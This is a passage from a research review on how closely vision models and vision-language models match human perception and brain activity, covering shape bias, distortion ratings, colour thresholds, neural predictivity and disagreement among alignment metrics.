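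They then asked the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture". They also had a language model write new prompts, gave it the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and had it try again. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question, and changing the wording could move it to anywhere from 49% to 72%. Accuracy (the share of answers that named either the shape or the texture) hardly changed. The prompt search used the test images, so the range may be narrower on new images.

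Changing the image had a much larger effect. Adding noise raised the same model's shape bias to 92%, and shuffling small patches of the image lowered it to 6%. Such changes work by damaging one of the cues, and they reduce accuracy. A prompt doesn't change the pixels or, in the usual design, the encoder's output. So if new wording switches an answer from the shape to the texture, that output must already have contained information about the texture.

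Gavrikov and colleagues also found that three models put nearly all their probability on one cue when asked the neutral question. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture only 17.7% of the time. The language model seems to use largely one cue, even when the encoder has passed on both.

Instructions can also reduce people's shape bias, but they don't eliminate it. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. That drop of about 26 points is somewhat larger than the 19-point drop that prompts produced in InternVL, although the people started with a much higher shape bias.

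### Cues that prompts cannot reach

Later models follow some instructions almost completely and others hardly at all. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven kinds of image in which different cues suggest different objects. For example, one object fills the left half and another the right, or one supplies the coarse pattern and another the fine detail. The table shows how often Gemma-4-12B chose the object indicated by a cue, counting only answers that matched one of the cues.

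| Cue | People | Model, neutral question | Model, prompt naming the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half of the image | 49% | 28% | 100% |
| Text written over the object | 33% | 7% | 99% |
| Object in the foreground | 60% | 52% | 76% |
| Coarse pattern | 80% | 44% | 57% |

A prompt can make the model read the text or look at one side, but it can't make the model favour coarse patterns as strongly as people do. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover with simple decoders from the visual information that reaches the language model, so a prompt may have had little information to draw on.

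The researchers then trained a few extra inputs, called steering tokens, and added them to the image patches inside the encoder. These raised the chosen foreground, background, coarse or fine cue to 87–99%, compared with at most 68% for prompts on the same models. The original weights stayed the same, but the tokens can change how the encoder processes the patches before they reach the language model. The tokens also pass into the language model and act there like a learned prompt, so the improvement may not come entirely from a change in the visual information.

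## Whether larger and more accurate models see more like people

Human judgments are expensive to collect, and training on them can lower a model's accuracy or help with only one kind of task. Developers would not need this training if models came to agree with people anyway as they grew larger. Some networks made more human-like errors and joined broken contours better after training on more images, which suggests that this may happen.

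When developers scale up a model, they usually increase its size, the number of different training images, and the length of training together. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) varied model size and the amount of data under controlled conditions, training more than 600 models from scratch. Agreement with behaviour kept improving with scale, and their fitted curves predict almost perfect agreement for large enough models. This is the best evidence that special interventions may be unnecessary. But the prediction extrapolates beyond the models they tested, and those models' ability to predict the activity of neurons had already levelled off.

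### Ratings of distorted images

Scale seems to have the opposite effect on agreement about small visual differences. A common test uses TID2013, a set of 25 photographs, each altered by 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. That makes 3,000 pairs of an original and a distorted copy, and people have rated the quality of each copy. To score a model, researchers compute how far each distortion moves the encoder's representation,

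$$d = \lVert \phi(I) - \phi(I_{\text{distorted}}) \rVert ,$$

and then the rank correlation between these distances and the average ratings. A model agrees well with people if the distortions that look worst to them also move its representation furthest.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to vision transformers from a public collection in which size and training vary systematically. Larger models agreed less with people. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same. Showing a model the same images more times lowered agreement, especially in the largest models. Stronger data augmentation and stronger regularisation also lowered agreement.

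The researchers attribute the effect of repetition to overfitting. That can't be the whole explanation, because augmentation and regularisation normally reduce overfitting, and both made agreement worse. These changes all usually make a model better at classifying. Ignoring distortion helps a classifier, since a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and augmentation trains it to do so.

People also ignore the noise when they name the dog, but they can still see it when asked about the picture's quality. The test measures distance only at the encoder's final output, which may be specialised for naming objects while earlier layers still respond to the distortion. Repeating the test at each layer would show whether larger models are less sensitive to distortion throughout or only at the end.

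Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also followed one OpenCLIP model through its training in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (2025), testing saved copies from its random starting weights to epoch 65. Its accuracy on small photographs in 100 categories rose throughout. Its preference for texture on cue-conflict images was strong at first and then declined, and noise reduced its accuracy by a smaller proportion later in training. Agreement with the TID2013 ratings peaked in the early epochs and then fell, so the model's sensitivity to distortion became less human-like while its use of shape became more so.

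Across the saved copies, agreement with people on distortions had a correlation of 0.85 with texture preference, 0.84 with sensitivity to noise and −0.80 with accuracy. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that a single shift from simple visual features to more abstract ones explains all of these changes. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because any two quantities that drift steadily during one training run will be correlated. Part of the link with noise may also be almost automatic, because people rate noise as damaging, and a model whose representation hardly changes when noise is added will disagree with those ratings.

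### Colour thresholds

Another low-level test concerns the smallest colour differences that people can detect. In 1942 David MacAdam showed that the colours people cannot tell apart from a given reference colour form an ellipse on a colour chart, and that the ellipse's size and direction depend on the reference. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compared about 50 encoders with such ellipses, computed from a standard formula for perceived colour difference.

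They used 18 reference hues at four levels of saturation. They sampled 500 colours around each reference colour, 250 inside the ellipse and 250 outside, and showed each to the encoder as a plain patch. They then took the 250 patches whose representations were closest to that of the reference and compared this set with the 250 colours inside the ellipse. The score is the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 1. The best encoder scored only about 0.22. VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, was competitive with much larger and newer models.

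The score of 0.22 is hard to interpret because it is worse than chance. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the ellipse, giving a score of 125/375, or 0.33, while a score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90. Taken literally, even the best encoder placed colours that people can distinguish from the reference closer to it than colours that people cannot. That conflicts with the researchers' own maps, in which similarity partly follows the direction of the ellipses, so the calculation probably differed from the published description. The finding that larger models did no better than VGG16 may still hold after a correction, but 0.22 is not a reliable measure of how far encoders are from people.

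### Grouping shapes, colours and objects

Gestalt psychologists study how people organise what they see into wholes, for example by completing a partial shape or grouping things that look alike. *More Accurate, Less Human* compares 45 models with people on four tasks of this kind, using human data from earlier experiments.

| Task | Test images | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object from its black silhouette | 80 | Answers of ten people |
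| Choose the odd colour out of three | 120 | Judgments of colour similarity |
| Count the colours of the dots in a scatterplot | 40 | A limit of about 6 to 12 colours |
| Choose the odd object out of three | 500 | The most common human choice |

Fifteen of the models are encoders, whose choices are inferred from the distances between their representations or from a simple decoder. The other 30 answer in words. Seven are small open vision-language models, and 23 are commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

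Only the silhouettes allow a comparison between accuracy and human-like errors, because the correct name and the usual human answer can differ. People named 71.9% of them correctly, and 34 of the models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5 were among those 34 and also reached the human ceiling for error consistency. The scores are imprecise because there are only 80 images, but they show that a very accurate model can make errors much like people's.

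More accurate models were somewhat more human-like overall, despite the study's title, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and error consistency. In the published scores, error consistency averages 0.28 among the 11 models that did no better than people and 0.40 among the 34 that did, but within the second group its correlation with accuracy is close to zero. Greater accuracy appears to bring more human-like errors until a model is about as accurate as people, and to make little difference after that.

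A model's success on one task was also a poor predictor of its success on the others, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency on silhouettes but picked the same odd object as people only 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have got by always choosing the first position. DINOv2 was the best encoder for colours and CLIP the best for objects. GPT-5 Nano, a small model in its family, beat every encoder on both odd-one-out tasks, but its errors on silhouettes were much less human-like than those of the larger versions.

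Accuracy and agreement with people can also diverge on a task where people have a definite limit, because a model that keeps improving must eventually become less like them. In the counting task, people can no longer keep groups of dots separate once there are too many colours, and no family of models showed the same limit.

These results can't isolate the effect of size, because the companies don't disclose how large their models are, and newer models also differ in their training. They do show that high accuracy alone doesn't make a model see like people, and that results on any one of the four tasks can't replace results on the others.

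### Predicting brain activity from a model

Researchers can also compare models with brains. They show the same images to a model and to a person or monkey, and test whether the model's representations predict the recorded activity. Since the numbers in a representation don't correspond one to one with neurons, the researchers first fit a weighted sum. If $y$ lists a neuron's responses to the images and each row of $X$ is the model's representation of one image, the fitted weights minimise

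$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term discourages large weights, which would fit the noise in the recordings. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to images not used in the fitting, and compute the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that the model explains, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

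The most carefully controlled evidence for scale comes from Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels, and varied model size, length of training and type of image separately. The brain data included scans of eight people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. Larger models and longer training both improved predictions of the brain data. Models trained on 10 million everyday photographs gave better predictions than models trained on the same number of satellite or microscope images.

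The gains from size were small. Increasing model size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of the benefit was in higher-level areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, rather than in early visual areas. A larger model also gives the regression more numbers to combine, which may explain some of the improvement. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached half of its final score after about 2% of its training.

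*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) describes similar diminishing returns across several kinds of brain recording. Adding data and computation improved predictions of the recordings more than enlarging the models did, but all of these gains levelled off. Small models differed markedly by architecture, but these differences shrank as data and computation increased.

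### The claim that accurate models are getting worse

Linsley and colleagues go further and argue that the most accurate models are becoming *worse* models of primate vision. The first of their three datasets, from Brain-Score, contains recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. Models predicted these neurons better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point the best models explained about half of the variation. The best scores then fell as accuracy rose further.

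The second dataset contains recordings from neurons in the back part of the same area while monkeys looked at different places in natural images. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of models from a standard software library covering a decade of progress. Of these, 111 (about 30%) matched human accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet, and four surpassed it. As accuracy increased, agreement with the neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Agreement with the third dataset, the ClickMe maps, also rose and then fell.

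Linsley and colleagues think that highly accurate models have found clues that primates don't use, such as backgrounds and watermarks. As evidence, they cite the finding that models predict the responses of IT neurons better after harmonizing. On this view, a model can be accurate and still agree with human perception, but it has to be trained to agree.

The decline is less certain than the levelling off. The models in the library differ in many ways besides accuracy, and the trend lines follow only the best-matching models at each level of accuracy. Linsley and colleagues found that none of the factors they examined (the number of parameters, the number of layers, the training data and the type of architecture) explained why some of the more accurate models predicted neurons better than others. This counts against the idea that more scale will help, but it also means that they did not identify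 scale as the cause of the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their models under controlled conditions and found that the ability to predict neurons levelled off rather than fell.

The results from DINOv3 don't directly contradict those of Linsley and colleagues either. Raugel and colleagues compared sizes within one family and used scans of people, in which each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. Linsley and colleagues compared models of many kinds with recordings from monkeys. A small benefit from size within one family could coexist with a decline across families.

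In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault largely agrees with Linsley and colleagues. Models still explain only about half of the variation in inferior temporal cortex (IT), as they did ten years ago, and Mineault sees no sign that larger datasets will change this. Mineault is responding to the hypothesis that networks trained on large and varied datasets all converge on the same representation, which the brain would share. If that were true, neuroscientists could wait for models to improve.

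Mineault also cites a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar, who reversed the usual test and tried to predict a network's units from neural activity. This was harder than predicting neurons from the network. The usual test can miss such a mismatch because its regression gives near-zero weight to model features that don't help predict the neurons, so it doesn't penalise a model for features the brain lacks. Adversarially trained networks did better on the reversed test, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training removes patterns peculiar to networks.

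Using models to control neurons can also reveal hidden differences between the models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that had appeared to predict neural activity equally well. The researchers used each model to generate images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its usual range, and some models did this better than others. Ordinary prediction scores may therefore have levelled off partly because the test can no longer separate good models.

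Model size may be the wrong thing to look at. Mahner and colleagues broke the similarity patterns of 162 models into dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. The models' size and performance did not explain which dimensions they shared. But models with more of the shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in the monkey inferior temporal cortex.

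### Texture in the brain's response

A model that predicts brain activity well might not recognise objects as people do. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026), a preprint from August, attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture. This could be true even though people strongly prefer to name objects by their shape, because activity in the visual cortex can still carry a lot of information about texture.

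In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed 200 photographs of objects in three versions: the original, a synthetic image that kept the texture but not the object, and the object without its background. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The researchers then gave the same images to five networks and measured how well the similarities between images in each network predicted those in the recordings.

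The match was closest when people viewed the textures. When people viewed the original photographs, a network given the originals predicted their brain activity only slightly better than one given the textures. The networks' representations of recognisable objects therefore added little to the prediction.

The experiment may overstate the role of texture. Loke and colleagues made the textures with VGG-19, so the images preserve the patterns that such networks are good at describing. Scalp recordings also combine activity from large areas of the brain, and participants watched a rapid stream of pictures without having to recognise anything. Recordings from individual neurons during a recognition task might depend more on shape. Even if networks and people are both sensitive to texture, the networks' sensitivity may not be very human-like. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations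 in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between how networks represent textures and how people perceive them.

### Training on brain recordings

If scale alone won't close the gap, researchers can train models on brain recordings instead of only testing against them. In 2022 Joel Dapello and colleagues fine-tuned a network to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex while it kept learning to recognise objects. Networks that matched IT more closely also agreed better with human behaviour and were more robust to adversarial perturbations. These benefits extended to images of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. The result is useful evidence because the networks were not trained directly for robustness or agreement with human behaviour, although the small range of examples was a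 limitation, as it was with similarity judgments.

In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building models trained on vast amounts of human or mouse brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it.

Monkey recordings contain some information that current networks lack. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used an illusion in which watching steady motion makes a still object appear to shift in the opposite direction. People reported the shift, and the position signalled by monkeys' IT neurons shifted in the same way. Feed-forward, recurrent and video networks all encoded the object's position accurately but showed no such shift. Greater accuracy makes a network less human-like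 here, because people get the position wrong. Kar produced similar shifts in the networks by transforming their representations in the way that motion had changed the IT neurons' responses.

Monkeys are not a perfect substitute for people, however. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by various rules. They could apply many rules, such as living versus non-living, to new pictures, but failed with categories that depend on human culture. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Monkey recordings may therefore help a model see position or shape more as people do, but the distinctions that monkeys don't make would have to come from human judgments or language.

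## Whether a higher score means that perception has changed

Training with altered images, new objectives or human data can raise a model's agreement with people. Such a gain has at least six possible explanations, and several can apply to the same model. The table lists an observation for each explanation that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation of the gain | Observation that would point to it |
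|---|---|
| The model uses new evidence | It gets better at images that contain only that evidence, and loses more accuracy than before when the evidence is missing from ordinary photographs |
| It lost access to a competing cue | It gets worse at images that contain only the competing cue, and no better at the rest |
| Its answer preferences moved | The gain remains when researchers show the model an unrelated image, or disappears when they adjust its bias towards each category |
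| Its accuracy moved closer to people's | Any other change that gives the original model the same accuracy raises the score as much |
| It learned the test | The gain disappears with new images, new participants or a different procedure |
| The difference is noise | The confidence interval for the difference, over images, people and training runs, includes zero |

A model that has stopped using texture can appear to have learned shape. Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images, leaving it only inside the object's outline. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images had raised it on the standard test. The ordinary networks had learned nothing new, so a gain of that size doesn't require a better representation of shape.

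In *The Shape of Events* (2026), researchers used distillation to make a classifier favour edges, and its answers to cue-conflict images moved towards shape. As a second test, they cut photographs into finer and finer mosaics. The retrained model lost accuracy faster than the original, so it depended more on the arrangement of the image. A preference for certain answers would not by itself produce this, but losing the use of texture could, because a model with fewer cues loses more accuracy when one is removed. The researchers claim only a shift in preference, not a reduction in the use of texture.

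A model can also score well on a test without perceiving images as people do. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained to sort images into just eight classes derived from CLIP. These networks agreed with the THINGS similarity judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison. Most THINGS triplets depend on broad distinctions, so separating a few large groups may be enough for a high score.

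### Whether the measures agree with one another

A gain on one measure of agreement may not mean a gain on others, because the measures do not appear to reflect a single underlying quality. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared how 69 measures rank 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between measures. Some pairs were negatively correlated, though behavioural measures that used the same human data agreed strongly.

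In a smaller comparison of 42 models, agreement with odd-one-out judgments correlated more strongly with how well the models predicted activity in early visual cortex than with other behavioural measures. Agreement with human attention maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. However, the threshold for significance was strict, and with 42 models only correlations of about 0.5 or more would have passed it.

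Noise also lowers these correlations. If chance accounts for half of the variation between models on each of two measures, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. The measures may therefore correlate more strongly than 0.198, but they would still be far from interchangeable.

More recent results support the same conclusion. The ranking of models changed across the four grouping tasks in *More Accurate, Less Human*, and between mild and severe distortions in the analysis by Xu and colleagues.

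*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) reports strong correlations between measures of behaviour and measures of representation, but it compared machines with other machines. Two networks of similar design and training will be alike on almost any measure, and networks vary less in how closely they resemble people than in how closely they resemble each other.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a gain that did carry over to other measures. Agreement with ClickMe maps, agreement with Clicktionary maps and agreement with people on the masking test correlated more strongly with one another when the comparison included harmonized networks. Adding a group of models that score high on all three measures will raise the correlations even if the measures are unrelated in other models. The result is therefore better evidence for the harmonizer, which used only one of the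 three measures in training, than for a general link between them.

Averaging many measures doesn't solve the problem. In the Brain-Score data that Ahlert and colleagues analysed, behavioural scores varied more than neural ones and so dominated the average. The two models with the best overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural measures. When the researchers averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new order correlated with the original at only 0.47. An intervention could therefore raise a model's overall rank without making it better at predicting neural responses.

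### Predicting people without working like them

A model could match people on many measures and still work differently. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that a network's success in predicting human answers or brain activity doesn't show that it shares a mechanism with human vision. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has entirely different workings.

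Their best evidence comes from simulations by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels revealed the category. They compared the network's similarity structure with that of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. When categories with similar neural responses also had patches close together in the image, the network matched the neurons as well as networks trained on unaltered photographs did. The researchers chose the patch positions using the neural data, so the simulation shows only that such a match is possible. But natural photographs contain similar coincidences, because objects of the same shape often share a texture.

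Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one property of the image and test whether the model and people respond alike. They count the cue-conflict test as an example. Benchmarks that average over all their images discard information about the effect of each property, and Brain-Score does so even with data from experiments that varied one property at a time.

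In their reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims for neural networks are exaggerated and that important differences from people remain, but they think these differences may not last. Networks used to be much less robust than people and to prefer texture to shape, but neither is true of every network now. For many of the psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, no older model that works from actual images succeeds either. They also argue that an explanation that predicts nothing can't be trusted, so researchers need both explanation and prediction.

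Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for both the broad organisation of human cognition and individual effects. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accept that networks often reach human accuracy using different strategies from people. They think this problem is getting worse, but expect better data and learning algorithms to fix it.

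These replies give good reasons to keep using networks in vision science. They don't show that a high predictive score implies a shared mechanism, and Wichmann and colleagues don't claim that it does. The criticism also applies to training interventions. Even when two models differ only in their training, we can't tell from a better average score which property of the images produced it.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the best-predicting model is the right one. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 models to predict the THINGS judgments, then used one model to generate artificial answers as variable as human ones. They then refitted all 20 models from scratch to these answers. If prediction identifies the right model, the one that generated the answers should predict them best.

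The model that had produced the artificial judgments ranked first less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million judgments, and less than half the time with 100,000, a more typical number. Guessing would succeed only 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, since one version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had produced the judgments. Keeping the number of adjustable values fixed didn't help. Less flexible transformations made the right model easier to identify but predicted people's judgments less well.

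In a real experiment, the true process is human vision, which is not one of the candidate models. The result matters most for scores that researchers compute after fitting a transformation, because the fitting can hide a difference between two models or two versions of one model. Avitan and Golan recommend testing on images for which the models make different predictions.

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with brain scans. They compared 47 models with scans of ten people who had watched short videos. In most brain regions, several very different models predicted brain activity about as well as the best one. By one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity did, or better.

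The researchers therefore added a stricter test. They measured how similar a brain region in one person was to every visual region in another person, which gave a profile of high and low values. They then computed the same profile for a layer of a model and correlated the two. The profiles were very stable between people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with nearly equal ordinary scores differed sharply on this test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claims that models and brains share computations need stronger evidence.

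### Which kind of agreement makes a model easier to understand

People might find a more human-like model easier to understand, which is one practical reason to want one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with six vision transformers. Two had been trained on category labels, and the other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, which are large general-purpose encoders.

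The researchers broke each model's representation into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something in an image, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it responded, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

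On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger label-trained model scored 86. The foundation models, which were the same size, scored between 71 and 80. The table shows how scores on this task correlated with three kinds of agreement with people.

| Kind of agreement | Correlation with the clicking score |
|---|---|
| Using the same image regions | 0.14 |
| Fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS, Levels) | −0.41, 0.20 |
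| Coarse similarity judgments (THINGS, Levels) | 0.84, 0.71 |

Only the correlation with THINGS was significant ($p = 0.036$). The pattern was similar for the descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when a model's broad categories match people's, and that using the same image regions as people or matching their fine similarity judgments doesn't help.

Six models are too few to establish this. The study tested 15 correlations between agreement and interpretability. The three significant ones all pair THINGS with closely related measures of interpretability, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. The models also differed in how small an area their features responded to, which predicted the clicking score even better (0.91).

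The result for Levels also conflicts with the tests of AligNet, in which the original DINOv2 agreed with people on coarse triplets much more than a label-trained transformer did. Given the clicking scores that Colin and colleagues report, the correlation could be 0.71 only if their larger label-trained model agreed with people more than DINOv2 did. The two studies must have used different versions of the models or measured agreement differently. A better test would measure the interpretability of the same encoders before and after AligNet training.

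### Checking a result

A convincing intervention study would include six checks:

1. A matched baseline, which has the same design, images and amount of training but lacks the ingredient under test. The 11 networks of Chang Ortega and colleagues, which differed mainly in their objective, come close.
2. Shuffled human data, to find out whether the content of the data matters or just the extra training.
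3. A test-time baseline, such as showing blurred images to the original model.
4. New images and new observers, preferably from a separate experiment.
5. Several measures that don't usually rise and fall together.
6. A causal test inside the model, which changes one part and measures the effect on the answers.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a classifier on people's answers to distorted photographs, and its error consistency rises from 0.22 to 0.31. They could report that they had closed 43% of the gap to the human ceiling of 0.43. The checks might add results like the invented ones below.

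| Version of the model | Accuracy | Error consistency, original experiment | Error consistency, new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Trained on correct labels | 79% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Trained on shuffled human answers | 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Trained on human answers | 74% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Original, with blurred test images | 74% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Original encoder with the new readout | 75% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
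| New encoder with the original readout | 79% | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Training on correct labels accounts for 0.03 of the 0.09 gain. Training on human answers shuffled among images with the same category and distortion adds another 0.03, so this part comes from people's general tendencies or from the drop in accuracy. People's answers to the individual images account for only the remaining 0.03. If the 95% interval for that last difference runs from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is probably real in the original experiment, but it disappears in the new one.

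Blurring the test images gives almost the same score without any training. The last two rows show the results of swapping the encoder and readout between the two versions. The new readout produces nearly the whole gain with the original encoder, while the new encoder adds almost nothing. Swapping parts can break a model, because an encoder and a readout adapt to each other, but an accuracy of 79% suggests that this one still works. If shape sensitivity and odd-one-out accuracy also stayed the same, the researchers should conclude that training changed how the model answers, with little evidence that it changed what the encoder represents.

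The conclusion would be different if the trained model kept its score of 0.31 in the new experiment, the shuffled version fell to 0.25 in both experiments, and the new encoder with the original readout produced most of the gain. Even then, researchers would need to change specific information inside the encoder to find out which information the model had started to use. *EVA* (2026) proposes a related test for a classifier that processes an image in a series of glimpses. Researchers would replace some of the locations the model selects with places where people had looked, and keep everything else fixed. Any change in accuracy would then come from the change in glimpse locations.

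### Whether human-like perception is safer

Advocates of human-like vision expect it to make systems more robust and their mistakes easier to anticipate. Training on macaque recordings and AligNet training improved some kinds of robustness. Anticipating mistakes is useful because an operator who can guess when a camera will fail can take over sooner.

But a model that sees as people do may also make people's mistakes. Some vision-language models already err in the human direction on a visual illusion, and training on human answers can lower accuracy. Shared mistakes are a particular problem when a person and a model check each other's work. Suppose an inspector and a model each miss a share $q$ of defects. If $\kappa$ is their error consistency on the defective items, the share that both miss is

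$$q^2 + \kappa\, q(1-q) .$$

If a human inspector and a model each miss 10% of defects and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1%. If their error consistency is 0.43, the level found between people on the model-vs-human benchmark, both miss about 4.9%. Making the model this human-like without making it more accurate would therefore let almost five times as many defects through. An equally accurate model with different weaknesses from the person's would be a better second inspector, though its errors might be harder to foresee.

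Colin and colleagues warn that a model with more interpretable features may still fail when conditions change, and they don't treat interpretability alone as evidence of safety.

Agreement in perception is also separate from agreement in goals, which is what "alignment" usually means in discussions of AI safety. A drone that recognises people as reliably as a human lookout could use that ability to rescue them or to attack them. Human-like perception can prevent accidents caused by a system misjudging what it sees, but it doesn't change the system's goals.
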